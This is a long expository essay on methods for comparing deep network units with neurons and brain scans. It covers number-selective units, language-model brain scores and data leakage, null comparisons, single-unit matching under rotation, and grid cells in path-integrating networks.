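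These units may respond to something that usually increases with number, such as the total length of the edges in an image. Between 1 dot and 16, this length increases 16-fold if the dots stay the same size and fourfold if their total area stays constant. The response of a unit driven by edge length would therefore vary with number in both sets of images, but differently in each. With enough images, the ANOVA would detect the difference and exclude the unit.

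With enough data, even a trivial effect of the image set disqualifies a unit. Zhang and Wu's count of zero therefore shows that the image set had some effect on every unit, but some units might still respond mainly to number. The requirement can be met, though, since about 60% of the units in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to report the number of dots still passed with 100 images per combination. A better criterion would use effect sizes, requiring number to explain at least some fixed share of a unit's variance and the image set to explain no more than a much smaller share. As one of the reviewers pointed out, Zhang and Wu reported no effect sizes. The same weakness applies to neurons selected with the same test and equally few images.

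The tuning curves add less evidence than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues used the same 336 images to select the units, find their preferred numbers and draw the curves. Grouping units by the number that produced their highest average response makes each group's curve peak at that number, even if the responses are random. The gradual decline on either side does not follow from the grouping, but it also appeared in the untrained network. Finding the preferred numbers with half the images and drawing the curves from the other half would have removed the guaranteed peak.

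Another of the original results does come from separate images. Nasr and colleagues trained a small second network to decide, from the responses of the selective units, whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So the units as a group carried information related to number. This doesn't show that any single unit represents number, or that the selected units are better at the task than other units.

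### Later results on number

In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. This removed what the network had learned but kept the same set of weight values. They still found units tuned to number. The full study was published as Kim and colleagues (2021), and KAIST, their university, describes how the tuning could arise. Some units respond more as the number of dots rises, and others respond less. If a later unit adds together a response that rises quickly then levels off and one that falls steadily, it will be most active for a number in between. Kim and colleagues treated this as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals, whereas Zhang and Wu took tuning in an untrained network as a sign of a faulty test.

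Nasr and colleagues had reported that silencing the units whose responses only rose or fell left the tuned units largely unchanged. This does not rule out KAIST's account, because Nasr's group had looked for rising and falling units only among those that passed the ANOVA. Any rising or falling units that also responded to the image set therefore stayed active.

Nasr and Nieder, two of the original authors, tested zero to four dots in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021). They used 600 images, about 40 per combination, and found that 10.5% of units were selective. With that many images, 2% or fewer remained selective in Zhang and Wu's test. But Nasr and Nieder's test was easier, because it used fewer numbers and an image without dots looks the same in every set. A fifth of the selective units preferred the empty image. In the untrained network, 16.9%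 of the units were selective, but their preferences clustered at the ends of the range and their average responses were much more variable, with a standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043 after training. Nasr and Nieder concluded that training refines a code for number that is already there. Their results are consistent with that, although steadier responses are not necessarily responses to number.

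Dots on a plain background are unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network might represent number only in more natural scenes. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested this with 16,000 computer-generated images of everyday objects. In a network trained to recognise the objects, 0.39% of the units passed the ANOVA. In a network trained to report their number, only 0.05% did, even though it performed far above chance. Number-selective units were thus rarer in the network that could count than in the one that could not, so their share is a poor guide to whether a network represents number.

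Brandes and colleagues suggest that information about number is spread across many units. They cite a 2024 study by Chapalain and colleagues in which removing the number-selective units from an object-trained network improved the decoding of number from the remaining units. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) also describes a group code for number that appeared in a trained AlexNet but not in an untrained one. The 3,601 units of the original study were therefore mostly not statistical flukes, but there is only weak evidence that they detect number, and better evidence that some object-trained networks carry information about number across many units.

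### Test sentences from the same passage

Held-out data are of little use if they resemble the training data for reasons unrelated to the question. This problem has affected studies that use language models to predict brain activity. These studies usually fit a linear mapping from the units in one layer to each recording site and report its accuracy on test data as a *brain score*. In an influential 2021 study of 43 models, Schrimpf and colleagues found that the 2019 model GPT2-XL scored best. For one set of brain scans, it seemed to account for all the variance that any model could explain.

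*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi et al., 2024) reanalysed the three sets of recordings from that study. In the main one, people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner measured blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue (voxels), with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test data, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Scans made close together in time tend to be similar whatever the person is reading (*autocorrelation*), so a model can predict a test scan fairly well just by identifying which passage the sentence came from.

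To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language. It gave similar features to sentences from the same passage, especially if they were close together, and unrelated features to sentences from different passages. When the sentences were divided randomly, this model scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments in the data set. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

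The remedy is to keep each passage entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. This reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Early and late layers had predicted best with shuffled sentences, but middle layers predicted best with whole passages held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 and −0.76, so an investigator using the shuffled scores to choose a layer would have chosen the wrong one. In another data set, in which people listened to stories, GPT2-XL no longer predicted any brain region significantly better than chance.

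Holding out whole passages does not remove simple features that occur in every passage. An untrained GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity, but sentence length and position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of the variance it explained. The architecture makes the network's activity depend on both features. One of its fixed functions gives its units a slightly positive average activity even when the weights are random. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activity across the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produced larger totals. The network also receives a signal for the position of each word, which produces similar activity for sentences at the same point in a passage.

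For the trained network, they added further features step by step. The table shows how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL each set of features could also explain:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding word meanings, regardless of context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
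| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT2-XL explained only 3–4% of the variance in the scans, before any correction for noise, and little of that required the model's processing of context. But when a simple feature and the model explain the same variance, the overlap does not show which one brain activity reflects. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, word position accounted for most of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Feghhi and colleagues note that activity in those recordings changes over the course of a sentence probably because the reader is building up its meaning. If so, word position may stand in for part of the language processing that the study was meant to find.

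In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to many more models and methods. They found that position and word rate (how quickly the words come) predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and fully explained the success of untrained ones. In the journal version, they add that many studies in the field avoid these problems.

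Other work suggests that brain scores are not merely artefacts. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that earlier correlations with brain scans remained after reducing the number of dimensions in the data, so an excess of features did not explain them. The number of features does affect comparisons between models, however. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) found that model size did not reliably predict brain scores once the number of features was held constant. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models significantly predicted brain activity in people listening to Mandarin, English and French. But neither how surprising the words were nor how compactly each layer represented them reproduced the pattern of scores across layers. A brain score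 can therefore be real and repeatable without showing which computation, if any, the model and the brain share.

### What a null comparison can rule out

A null comparison is useful if it removes the proposed cause of a match and keeps everything else. The main kinds keep different things:

| Null comparison | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Responses shuffled across stimuli | The set of responses and the whole search | Chance, including the best of many units |
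| Model activity shifted in time against the recording | Gradual changes in both | Autocorrelation |
| Random features, equal in number and smoothness | The flexibility of the mapping | A good fit that any large set of features would give |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the stimuli | Training as a necessary cause |

Shuffling is wrong for autocorrelated recordings because it destroys the gradual changes along with any real match, so almost any smoothly varying signal can score higher than the shuffled data. None of these comparisons can detect that a unit responds to a correlated feature rather than the proposed one, as AlexNet's supposed detector of sharp points did.

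A null comparison can also be too strict. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested language models against eight kinds of control, including random features, time-shifted activity and activity with shuffled layer labels. In 196 of 414 comparisons, the model beat a baseline of simple features, but in none did it also beat the best control. Requiring a model to beat the best of several controls puts it at a disadvantage. If a model and eight controls were all equally good, the model would come first only one time in nine. Jia reports that dropping any one kind of control did not let a model pass the full set of tests, so no single control was responsible. A larger concern is that only 35 of the 414 raw correlations were positive, so in most cases the models had no predictive success for the controls to explain.

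A negative result is informative only if the test can also produce a positive one. Jia therefore added positive controls, in which a match should exist. In one data set, activity patterns from different recording sessions matched, but in a second, patterns from different people did not match reliably. Zhang and Wu's network trained on number was also a positive control, showing that units could pass the ANOVA even with many images.

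Comparisons with untrained networks are the hardest of these to interpret. If an untrained network matches the brain as well as a trained one does, the architecture and the stimuli are enough to produce the match, so it is not evidence that training on the task produced the shared property. But the property may still be real, and the trained network may use it. Brains may also have the property before any learning, as Kim and colleagues proposed for number, and their theory would then predict a match in an untrained network.

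A trained and an untrained network can also get equal scores for different reasons, so an investigator should check whether the trained network explains anything on held-out data that the untrained one does not. The trained GPT2-XL does. Sentence length and position account for almost everything the untrained version explains, but for only 39% of what the trained version explains in the first experiment. Much of the rest comes from the meanings of individual words, which the network could only have learned from text.

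## Matching units to individual neurons

A brain score is computed from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, so even a high score on held-out data does not show that any one unit corresponds to any one neuron. Pairing them requires a stricter comparison, but that comparison can be too strict, because a neuron may have no single counterpart even in another animal of the same species.

### From single pairs to whole populations

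Pospisil and colleagues compared V4 neurons with AlexNet directly, using the strictest of the common methods. It pairs each neuron with the single unit whose response profile matches it best, and several neurons may share the same unit.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, relaxed the pairing so that it works for populations of different sizes. Their method gives each pair of unit i and neuron j a weight Tᵢⱼ and looks for the weights that minimise

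Σ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the two response profiles. All the weights add up to 1, with an equal share for every unit and an equal share for every neuron. Suppose two units have profiles a and b, and three neurons have profiles a, a and b. Each unit's share is 1/2 and each neuron's is 1/3. The two neurons with profile a need 2/3 between them, but the matching unit can supply only 1/2, so the other 1/6 has to come from the wrong unit. The distance is above zero even though every neuron has an exact copy among the units. Soft matching therefore measures how common each kind of tuning is, as well as whether it occurs.

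A linear mapping is looser, since it can combine any number of units to predict one neuron. Other methods compare whole populations instead of single units. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) measured how differently a population responds to each pair of stimuli, both in 37 models and in recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which lies near the end of the object-recognition pathway. They then compared the resulting tables of differences. Models that were better at classifying objects resembled IT more closely.

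| Method | Changes to the network that leave the score the same | What a good score shows about single units |
|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | Reordering the units or rescaling any of them | One unit's profile resembles one neuron's |
| Soft matching | Reordering the units | The two populations contain similar kinds of tuning in similar proportions |
| Linear mapping | Any reversible linear mixing of the units, if the fit has no penalty on weights | Nothing about any particular unit |
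| Differences between stimuli (ordinary distance) | Any rotation of the whole population's activity | Nothing about any particular unit |

The last method is stricter than a linear mapping in one respect, because stretching the activity in one direction changes the distances between stimuli. But neither method depends on what individual units respond to.

### Why a linear mapping cannot identify units

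Let X be a table of responses with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let w be the list of weights that best predicts a neuron. The prediction is Xw. A rotation R is a square table of numbers for which RRᵀ = I, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns exchanged and I changes nothing. Multiplying X by R creates a second network in which each unit is a mixture of the original units. If the weights become Rᵀw, the prediction is

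(XR)(Rᵀw) = X(RRᵀ)w = Xw.

The rotated network predicts every neuron exactly as well as the original, although its units represent different things. The rotation also leaves the sum of the squared regression weights unchanged, so the two networks predict equally well under ridge regression, which penalises that sum.

For example, suppose one unit responds to brightness b and another to size s, where b and s are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron responds only to brightness, the weights that predict it from the two units are 1 and 0. After a 45° rotation, the units respond to (b + s)/√2 and (b − s)/√2. Weights of 0.71 and 0.71 still recover brightness perfectly, but neither unit responds to brightness alone. The highest correlation between the neuron and any single unit falls from 1 to 0.71.

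Lasso regression uses a different penalty, which can reveal the rotation. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so it favours solutions that use few units.

Whether a network's units could produce a rotated version of their layer's values depends on their activation functions, the fixed functions that units apply to their sums. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without activation functions, where the next layer's weights can absorb any rotation, so the output stays the same. Many modern units use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, so they cannot produce the negative values that a rotated layer usually contains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of units a *privileged basis* if something about the network favors aligning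 features with single units, but notes that features often fail to align even then.

### Face neurons and the β-VAE

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case for one-to-one matching in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They compared face-responsive neurons with units in a network whose training encourages each unit to represent a separate feature.

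The network, a β-VAE, is a kind of autoencoder. An encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, the activities of the *latent units*, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each latent unit, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. The preprint, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, gives the quantity that training maximises:

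E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild image x from the latent values z. The second is a penalty on how far the encoder's output departs from a standard bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. For one latent unit, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A unit that does not respond to the image keeps μ = 0 and σ = 1 and incurs no penalty. One that encodes a feature precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, incurs a penalty of 2.3 multiplied by β. A latent unit must therefore improve the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. The standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation, so it cannot favour particular units. But the encoder adds noise to each unit separately, which tends to make the penalty smaller when features are kept in separate units than when they are mixed.

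Higgins and colleagues trained 400 of these networks on 2,100 grey, frontal photographs of faces, with 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20. Without using the neural data, they selected 51 of the networks that separated features best. They judged separation by how consistently networks with the same β but different random starting weights learned the same units. One network had 11 informative latent units. Varying them one at a time changed features of the generated face such as hairstyle, age or smile.

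The recordings came from 159 neurons in AM, a face-selective patch of IT, in two macaques. The monkeys saw 2,100 faces three to five times each. Most of these were mirror images of the training photographs, but 62 were new to the networks.

#### The alignment score

To measure one-to-one correspondence, Higgins and colleagues used lasso regression to predict each neuron from all the latent units. They then asked whether one unit carried most of the weight. If p_d is unit d's share of the total weight and D is the number of units, the neuron's score is

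1 − H, where H = −Σ p_d log_D p_d.

H is 0 when one unit has all the weight and 1 when the weight is spread evenly. With three units and shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.58 and the score is 0.42. The overall score is an average in which neurons with larger total weights count more. It measures how concentrated the weights are, not prediction accuracy.

The β-VAEs scored about as high as equally small groups of real neurons did when compared with all 159 (p = 0.43 for the difference). The neuron groups did not reach 1 because many neurons in AM have similar tuning. The β-VAEs also scored higher than every alternative:

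- VGG-Face, a recognition network trained on almost a million photographs of 2,622 people;
- a classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE, trained to tell the 2,100 faces apart;
- an ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE, in which β is 1;
- principal and independent component analysis, two standard ways to break images into components;
- the active appearance model, which describes a face by the positions of 80 landmarks and the shading between them.

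A random baseline with equally sparse weights also scored lower, so the result does not come from sparseness alone. Across all 400 networks, the alignment score correlated at 0.96 with how well the network separated features. This correlation also held among networks with the same β, so the strength of the penalty is less likely to explain it.

Higgins and colleagues also tested whether the latent units matched individual neurons or only mixtures of them. They created artificial neurons from random weighted averages of the real ones, and the alignment scores fell sharply. This is the right kind of test, but the averaging did more than rotate the neural responses. All the weights were positive, so the artificial neurons resembled one another. Two such averages would correlate at about 0.64 even if the real neurons were uncorrelated. A random rotation would have changed only the units and kept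 the distances between responses to different faces.

#### Rebuilding faces from a few neurons

Higgins and colleagues also used the match to rebuild the 62 new faces from neural activity. For each latent unit, they used other faces to find the best-aligned neuron and fitted a line that predicted the unit's activity from that neuron alone. They then fed the predicted activities to the decoder, which had not been trained on these faces. The best β-VAE used 12 neurons, the ordinary VAE 27 and the autoencoder 30, although the last two rebuild faces better than the β-VAE from photographs.

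The predicted latent activities were closer to the true ones for the β-VAE than for any other model tested, though the evidence was weakest in the comparison with the autoencoder (one-sided p = 0.02). Human judges rated the β-VAE's pictures higher than the autoencoder's and about the same as the VAE's. The pictures are weaker evidence than the measured distances, because a decoder trained only on faces tends to produce a plausible face from almost any input.

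#### Limits of the face study

Single latent units account for only part of the neurons' activity. In about 10% of the neurons, roughly 16 cells, one latent unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the active appearance model. The full appearance model explained more of the population's activity than the β-VAE, whose few latent units cannot describe a face completely. Higgins and colleagues attribute this limitation to the small set of photographs, and a larger set yielded at least twice as many separate features.

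The units' meanings are also less clear than labels such as "age" and "smile" suggest. When 300 people chose among 17 descriptions for each unit, the most popular description received 32% of the votes on average, compared with 12% expected by chance. This share ranged from 11% for the least clear unit to 71% for the clearest. A unit can therefore match a neuron well without either having an obvious meaning.

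Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, compared networks of this kind with human brain scans. Raters could interpret most of the latent units, and the units predicted activity in the scans well. This extends the approach to people, but each voxel in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so the result does not test whether individual units match individual neurons.

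### Neurons with no simple tuning

The face study looked for neurons that a single unit could explain, but in many brain areas most neurons have no simple tuning. The medial entorhinal cortex, which helps animals keep track of their position, contains border cells, which fire near the edges of an enclosure, and grid cells. Most of its cells, however, have irregular firing patterns. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks could account for these cells too.

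In one study, researchers first predicted the activity of one mouse's neurons from another's, using 620 cells from 12 mice that were searching for food in an open arena. Pairing each neuron with the most similar neuron in another mouse captured only about half of the variation in its activity across the arena. A linear mapping with a ridge penalty captured nearly all of it for most neurons, and irregular cells were as predictable as grid cells. These results suggest that a network can fail a one-to-one test and still be as similar to a mouse as another mouse is. However, the data include only about 50 cells per mouse, so a neuron's true counterpart may exist but be missing from the sample.

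Nayebi and colleagues then tested how well networks could predict a mouse's neural activity, using other mice as the standard. Most of the networks received the animal's simulated velocity and learned to track its position. The best one learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire at particular locations, and used units whose activity cannot go below zero. A linear mapping from its units captured nearly 100% of the variation that another mouse could predict. The network still captured 90% when trained in an arena larger than the real one. For mice running along a virtual track it captured 82%, and adding visual landmarks to its input closed most of the remaining gap. A model made up almost entirely of grid cells did poorly.

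The mappings were fitted on a random 20% of locations and tested on the rest. Firing usually changes gradually across space, so many test locations must have been next to fitted ones, which made them easier to predict. Every network had this advantage, so the comparison between networks is more informative than the near-perfect score.

Nayebi and colleagues also silenced units in the best network. Silencing grid and border units had only a slightly different effect from silencing irregular units, and the network still performed well in both cases. They concluded that irregular cells are probably just as important for tracking position. This is further evidence that neat tuning is a poor guide to importance. But if the network can lose either group without much harm, the test has little power to rank them. It also provides no direct evidence about the mice, because a linear mapping does not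 show which unit corresponds to which neuron.

### The objection from effective dimensionality

A network might predict neurons well simply because its activity is varied enough to imitate almost anything. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, raised this objection to the work of Nayebi and colleagues, alongside a separate dispute about how grid-like units arise. They measured variety by *effective dimensionality*,

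(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the network's activity along one of its independent directions (its principal components). If three directions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, the result is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100 / 66, or about 1.5. Most of the activity varies in one direction, so the network counts as having little more than one dimension. If the variances are 1, 1 and 1, the result is 3² / 3 = 3. Both networks have three directions, but the second gives a linear mapping more to work with.

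Across the networks that Nayebi and colleagues compared, the prediction score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of effective dimensionality. Schaeffer and colleagues point to two other groups that found the same relationship, one with vision networks and monkey IT, the other with audio networks and human brain scans. They also cite an experiment in which regression was poor at identifying the correct network even though it was among the candidates.

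Higher dimensionality correlates with higher scores but may not cause them, since training on a demanding task could make activity both more varied and more brain-like. Still, dimensionality could explain the high scores without any mechanism shared by the network and the brain. Testing on held-out data does not rule this out, because a more varied set of units can predict new responses better for the same reason that it fits old ones better.

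One reply, from Yamins and Nayebi (2026) in *Contravariance Theory*, is that in vision, early layers best predict early areas and later layers best predict later ones. If only variety mattered, the most varied layer should predict every area best. This is a good answer for networks with many layers and recordings from several areas. It is less useful for the entorhinal study, which compared one hidden layer with one area.

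It also helps to test how well the neurons predict the units. If a network contains much that the brain lacks, its units may predict the neurons well while the neurons predict its units poorly. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes training that reduces this imbalance, mainly by making the units easier to predict from neurons. Effective dimensionality fell at the same time. This fits the suspicion that part of a network's variety has no counterpart in the recordings, which a score for predicting neurons from units would not reveal.

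### When single units should agree

If rotations leave both the output and the predictions unchanged, something else must explain why a network and a brain would develop the same units. Two theories published in 2026 offer explanations.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) considers efficiency in a population that must let later stages read out certain targets as weighted sums, while keeping its activity and the readout weights small. Rotation does not change the size of either, but firing rates cannot be negative, and this constraint favors some rotations over others. Whittington and Dorrell illustrate the idea with two neurons that encode two variables.

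Suppose the variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron follows one variable, the average squared activity, summed over the two neurons, is 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. If the neurons instead encode the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, the difference needs a constant added to keep it from going negative. The total rises to 1.17, so the separate code uses less activity. The result depends on which combinations of the variables occur. If the possible combinations fill a diamond instead of a square, so that the two variables are never extreme together, the total is 0.58 for the separate code and 0.33 for the mixed one. On this theory, a unit may respond to a mixture of variables because doing so requires less activity.

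Dorrell and colleagues prove more generally that if the tuning curves in an optimal population are different enough from one another, every optimal population contains the same tuning curves. The proof requires responses that cannot be negative, costs based on squared activity and squared weights, a population larger than the number of stimuli, and a truly optimal solution. Real networks and brains satisfy these conditions only approximately, if at all. The theorem also guarantees agreement only between systems that solve the same problem under the same costs, and investigators usually do not know whether two systems do.

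Yamins and Nayebi start instead from the difficulty of the task. They call their theory contravariance, after the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They show that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree up to a linear mapping must also agree unit by unit. The argument relies on the bend in the ReLU function. Suppose one network has two units that receive u and v, and another has two that receive (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Before the ReLU, a linear mapping turns one pair into the other. After it, the first network's responses bend where u = 0 or v = 0, and the second's bend where u = −v or u = v, so no weighted sum of the second pair can reproduce the first. If a linear mapping works both before and after the ReLU, the units must match.

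The theorem applies to units whose bend affects the next layer on inputs that actually occur. Let m be the smallest number of such units with which a network of this design can solve the task to a given accuracy, and d the number of units in the layer. The share of matched units is then at least

m / d.

If the task requires 80 units, at least 80% of the units in a 100-unit layer must match, but the guarantee falls to 8% for a 1,000-unit layer. Modern networks often have far more units than a task requires, so the theorem may guarantee little for them. A second theorem states that, for two sufficiently small solutions to a hard enough task, linear agreement at the last layer implies linear agreement at all earlier layers. Both theorems have versions for approximate agreement, but applying either to a brain means assuming that the brain resembles such a layered network and has been pushed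 towards a similarly small solution.

### Testing real units against rotated ones

An investigator can test whether single units have special status by applying a random rotation to the network's activations and repeating the match. If they have none, the score will not change. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for special directions of tuning in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found directions that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between networks and brains. Measures of single-unit agreement also distinguished models that standard population measures had scored about equally.

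*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes a reason for this consistency. Functions such as ReLU prevent a network from rotating its units freely, so some choices of unit may help it perform its task. Khosla and colleagues found that the directions brains and networks use have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

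Language models show a much weaker effect. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 of them, the largest with about 3 billion weights. They examined the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. When they matched units between models, the average held-out correlation was 0.27 for the real units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in every pair. They also matched single units to voxels in the language areas of people reading sentences, keeping whole passages out of the fitting:

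| Reading experiment | Real units | Randomly rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The real units did better than the rotated units in all 12 models and both experiments, but correlations this low are of little use for interpreting any one unit. The advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it is learned. Contravariance theory does not predict this advantage, because the residual stream has no ReLU or similar function acting on each unit. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may come from the training algorithm, which scales the change to each weight separately, or from neighbouring units that do have such a function.

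They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match on training data. On held-out data, this rotation gave a better match than the real units in every model and on every target, by a wide margin when the target was another model or a linguistic feature such as grammaticality. Khosla and colleagues found that in vision and hearing, the real units came much closer to matching as well as the best rotation. Matching single units to neurons is therefore more promising for networks that process images or sounds. In a language model, much of what can be matched lies along directions that combine many units, and sparse autoencoders are designed to recover this kind of structure.

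## Grid cells, where the training target shaped the match

Even a clear match between units and neurons may come from the output format the investigator chose for the network before training. Several formats can usually carry the same information, but in networks built to explain *grid cells*, the choice of format largely determined whether any hidden units resembled the neurons.

As a rat explores a box, each grid cell in its medial entorhinal cortex fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Each spot has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. *Place cells*, in the nearby hippocampus, each fire at one or several places with no regular spacing. Grid cells come in groups called modules, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A rodent has a handful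 of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with *path integration*, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, a rat that runs 3 metres north and then 4 metres east in the dark can work out that its starting point is 5 metres away, to the south-west.

### Networks trained to track position

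From 2018, several groups trained networks to do path integration and looked for grid cells among the hidden units. A simulated animal wandered around a box, and at each moment the network received the animal's velocity and had to output its position. Most of the networks were recurrent, so they could keep a running estimate of position.

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found grid-like units in networks trained to output position as coordinates, but the units formed square lattices in a square box. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in a more complex network whose output units imitated place cells. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that a computer model from such a different perspective had produced the biological pattern, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells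 in the Brain*.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) made the claim most fully in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, after criticising both earlier networks. Cueva and Wei's grids had the wrong shape. Banino's units scored no higher than blurred random noise on a standard measure of grid-likeness. When the simulated animal walked past the edge of the training box, their activity usually stayed at the value it had at the wall.

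Sorscher and colleagues fixed both of Banino's problems with a simpler network. Preventing negative activity in the hidden units gave regular hexagonal grids, and a penalty on large weights helped the network track position outside the box. They concluded that hexagonal grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints".

These networks learned to reproduce place cells with firing fields of a particular shape as well as to perform path integration, so path integration alone may not explain their grid cells. If it does, the match helps to explain why brains have grid cells. It would also encourage anyone who wants to interpret networks, because a task alone would have led a network to a code that physiologists recognise.

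### How the grid score works

Researchers usually use a *grid score* to decide whether a unit is grid-like. The version below is from *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which follows the standard procedure.

1. Divide the floor into small squares and average the unit's activity over all visits to each one. The result is a *rate map*.
2. Slide a copy of the rate map over the original by every possible distance and direction, and correlate the two wherever they overlap. The resulting map of correlations is the *autocorrelation*. For a hexagonal grid, it has a peak in the centre, where the copy has not moved, and six peaks around it.
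3. Remove the central peak, which every rate map produces, and the outer edge.
4. Rotate what remains by 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°, and correlate each rotated version with the unrotated one.
5. Calculate the score, where ρ is the correlation at each angle:

min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀).

A hexagonal pattern looks the same when rotated by 60° or 120°, but not by the other angles. If the correlations are 0.8 at 60° and 0.7 at 120°, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other angles, the score is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A square grid looks the same when rotated by 90°, so it gets a low or negative score.

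A pattern that is not a grid can still pass. Suppose a unit fires only at the three corners of an equilateral triangle. A shifted copy of its firing map lines up one field with another whenever the shift equals the step from one corner to another. There are six such steps, all equally long and 60° apart, so the autocorrelation has six evenly spaced peaks, as it does for a grid. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete's *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) showed a unit with a high score that had triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern. Wang and colleagues guard against this by also requiring at least four firing fields.

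Chance can also produce high scores. Assigning a random value to every point on the floor, blurring the result and setting negative values to zero produces a map with a few smooth blobs, known as low-pass filtered noise. Some of these maps have roughly hexagonal autocorrelations, and the best of several thousand can score highly. Their scores are therefore a better null comparison than a score of zero.

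### Five ways to report position

Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a box 2.2 metres across, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, random starting weights and output format. They counted a network as a good path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above 0.8. The second criterion is lenient for a network with many units.

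| Target | What the output units have to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | No grids |
| Polar | Distance and direction | No grids |
| Gaussian | Closeness to each of many places, as a bell curve | No grids, though some units scored high |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, minus a wider bell curve | Grids very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | The same subtraction, after scaling the narrow and wide curves so that each set sums to 1 across the output units | Grids at suitable widths |

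Most networks learned to track position, but few had a unit above the threshold. The exact share of networks with grids means little, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to the published ones, which should have favoured grids. The comparison between targets is more informative, because networks could path-integrate with any kind of target but developed grids almost only with the last kind.

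A series of earlier papers described their training target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that their code used a difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the target as described did not develop grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the heights of the Gaussians, and most networks scored about the same as filtered noise or worse. In a denser search of the most promising range, only one of 1,086 networks scored higher than those trained on a difference of softmaxes, and two others with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

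Even the successful networks almost all had a single grid spacing, whereas the brain has several modules with different spacings. The networks' spacing also increased steadily with the width of the bell curves in the training target. A spacing close to a rat's would therefore not be evidence for the model, because the researchers could have obtained it by choosing a suitable width.

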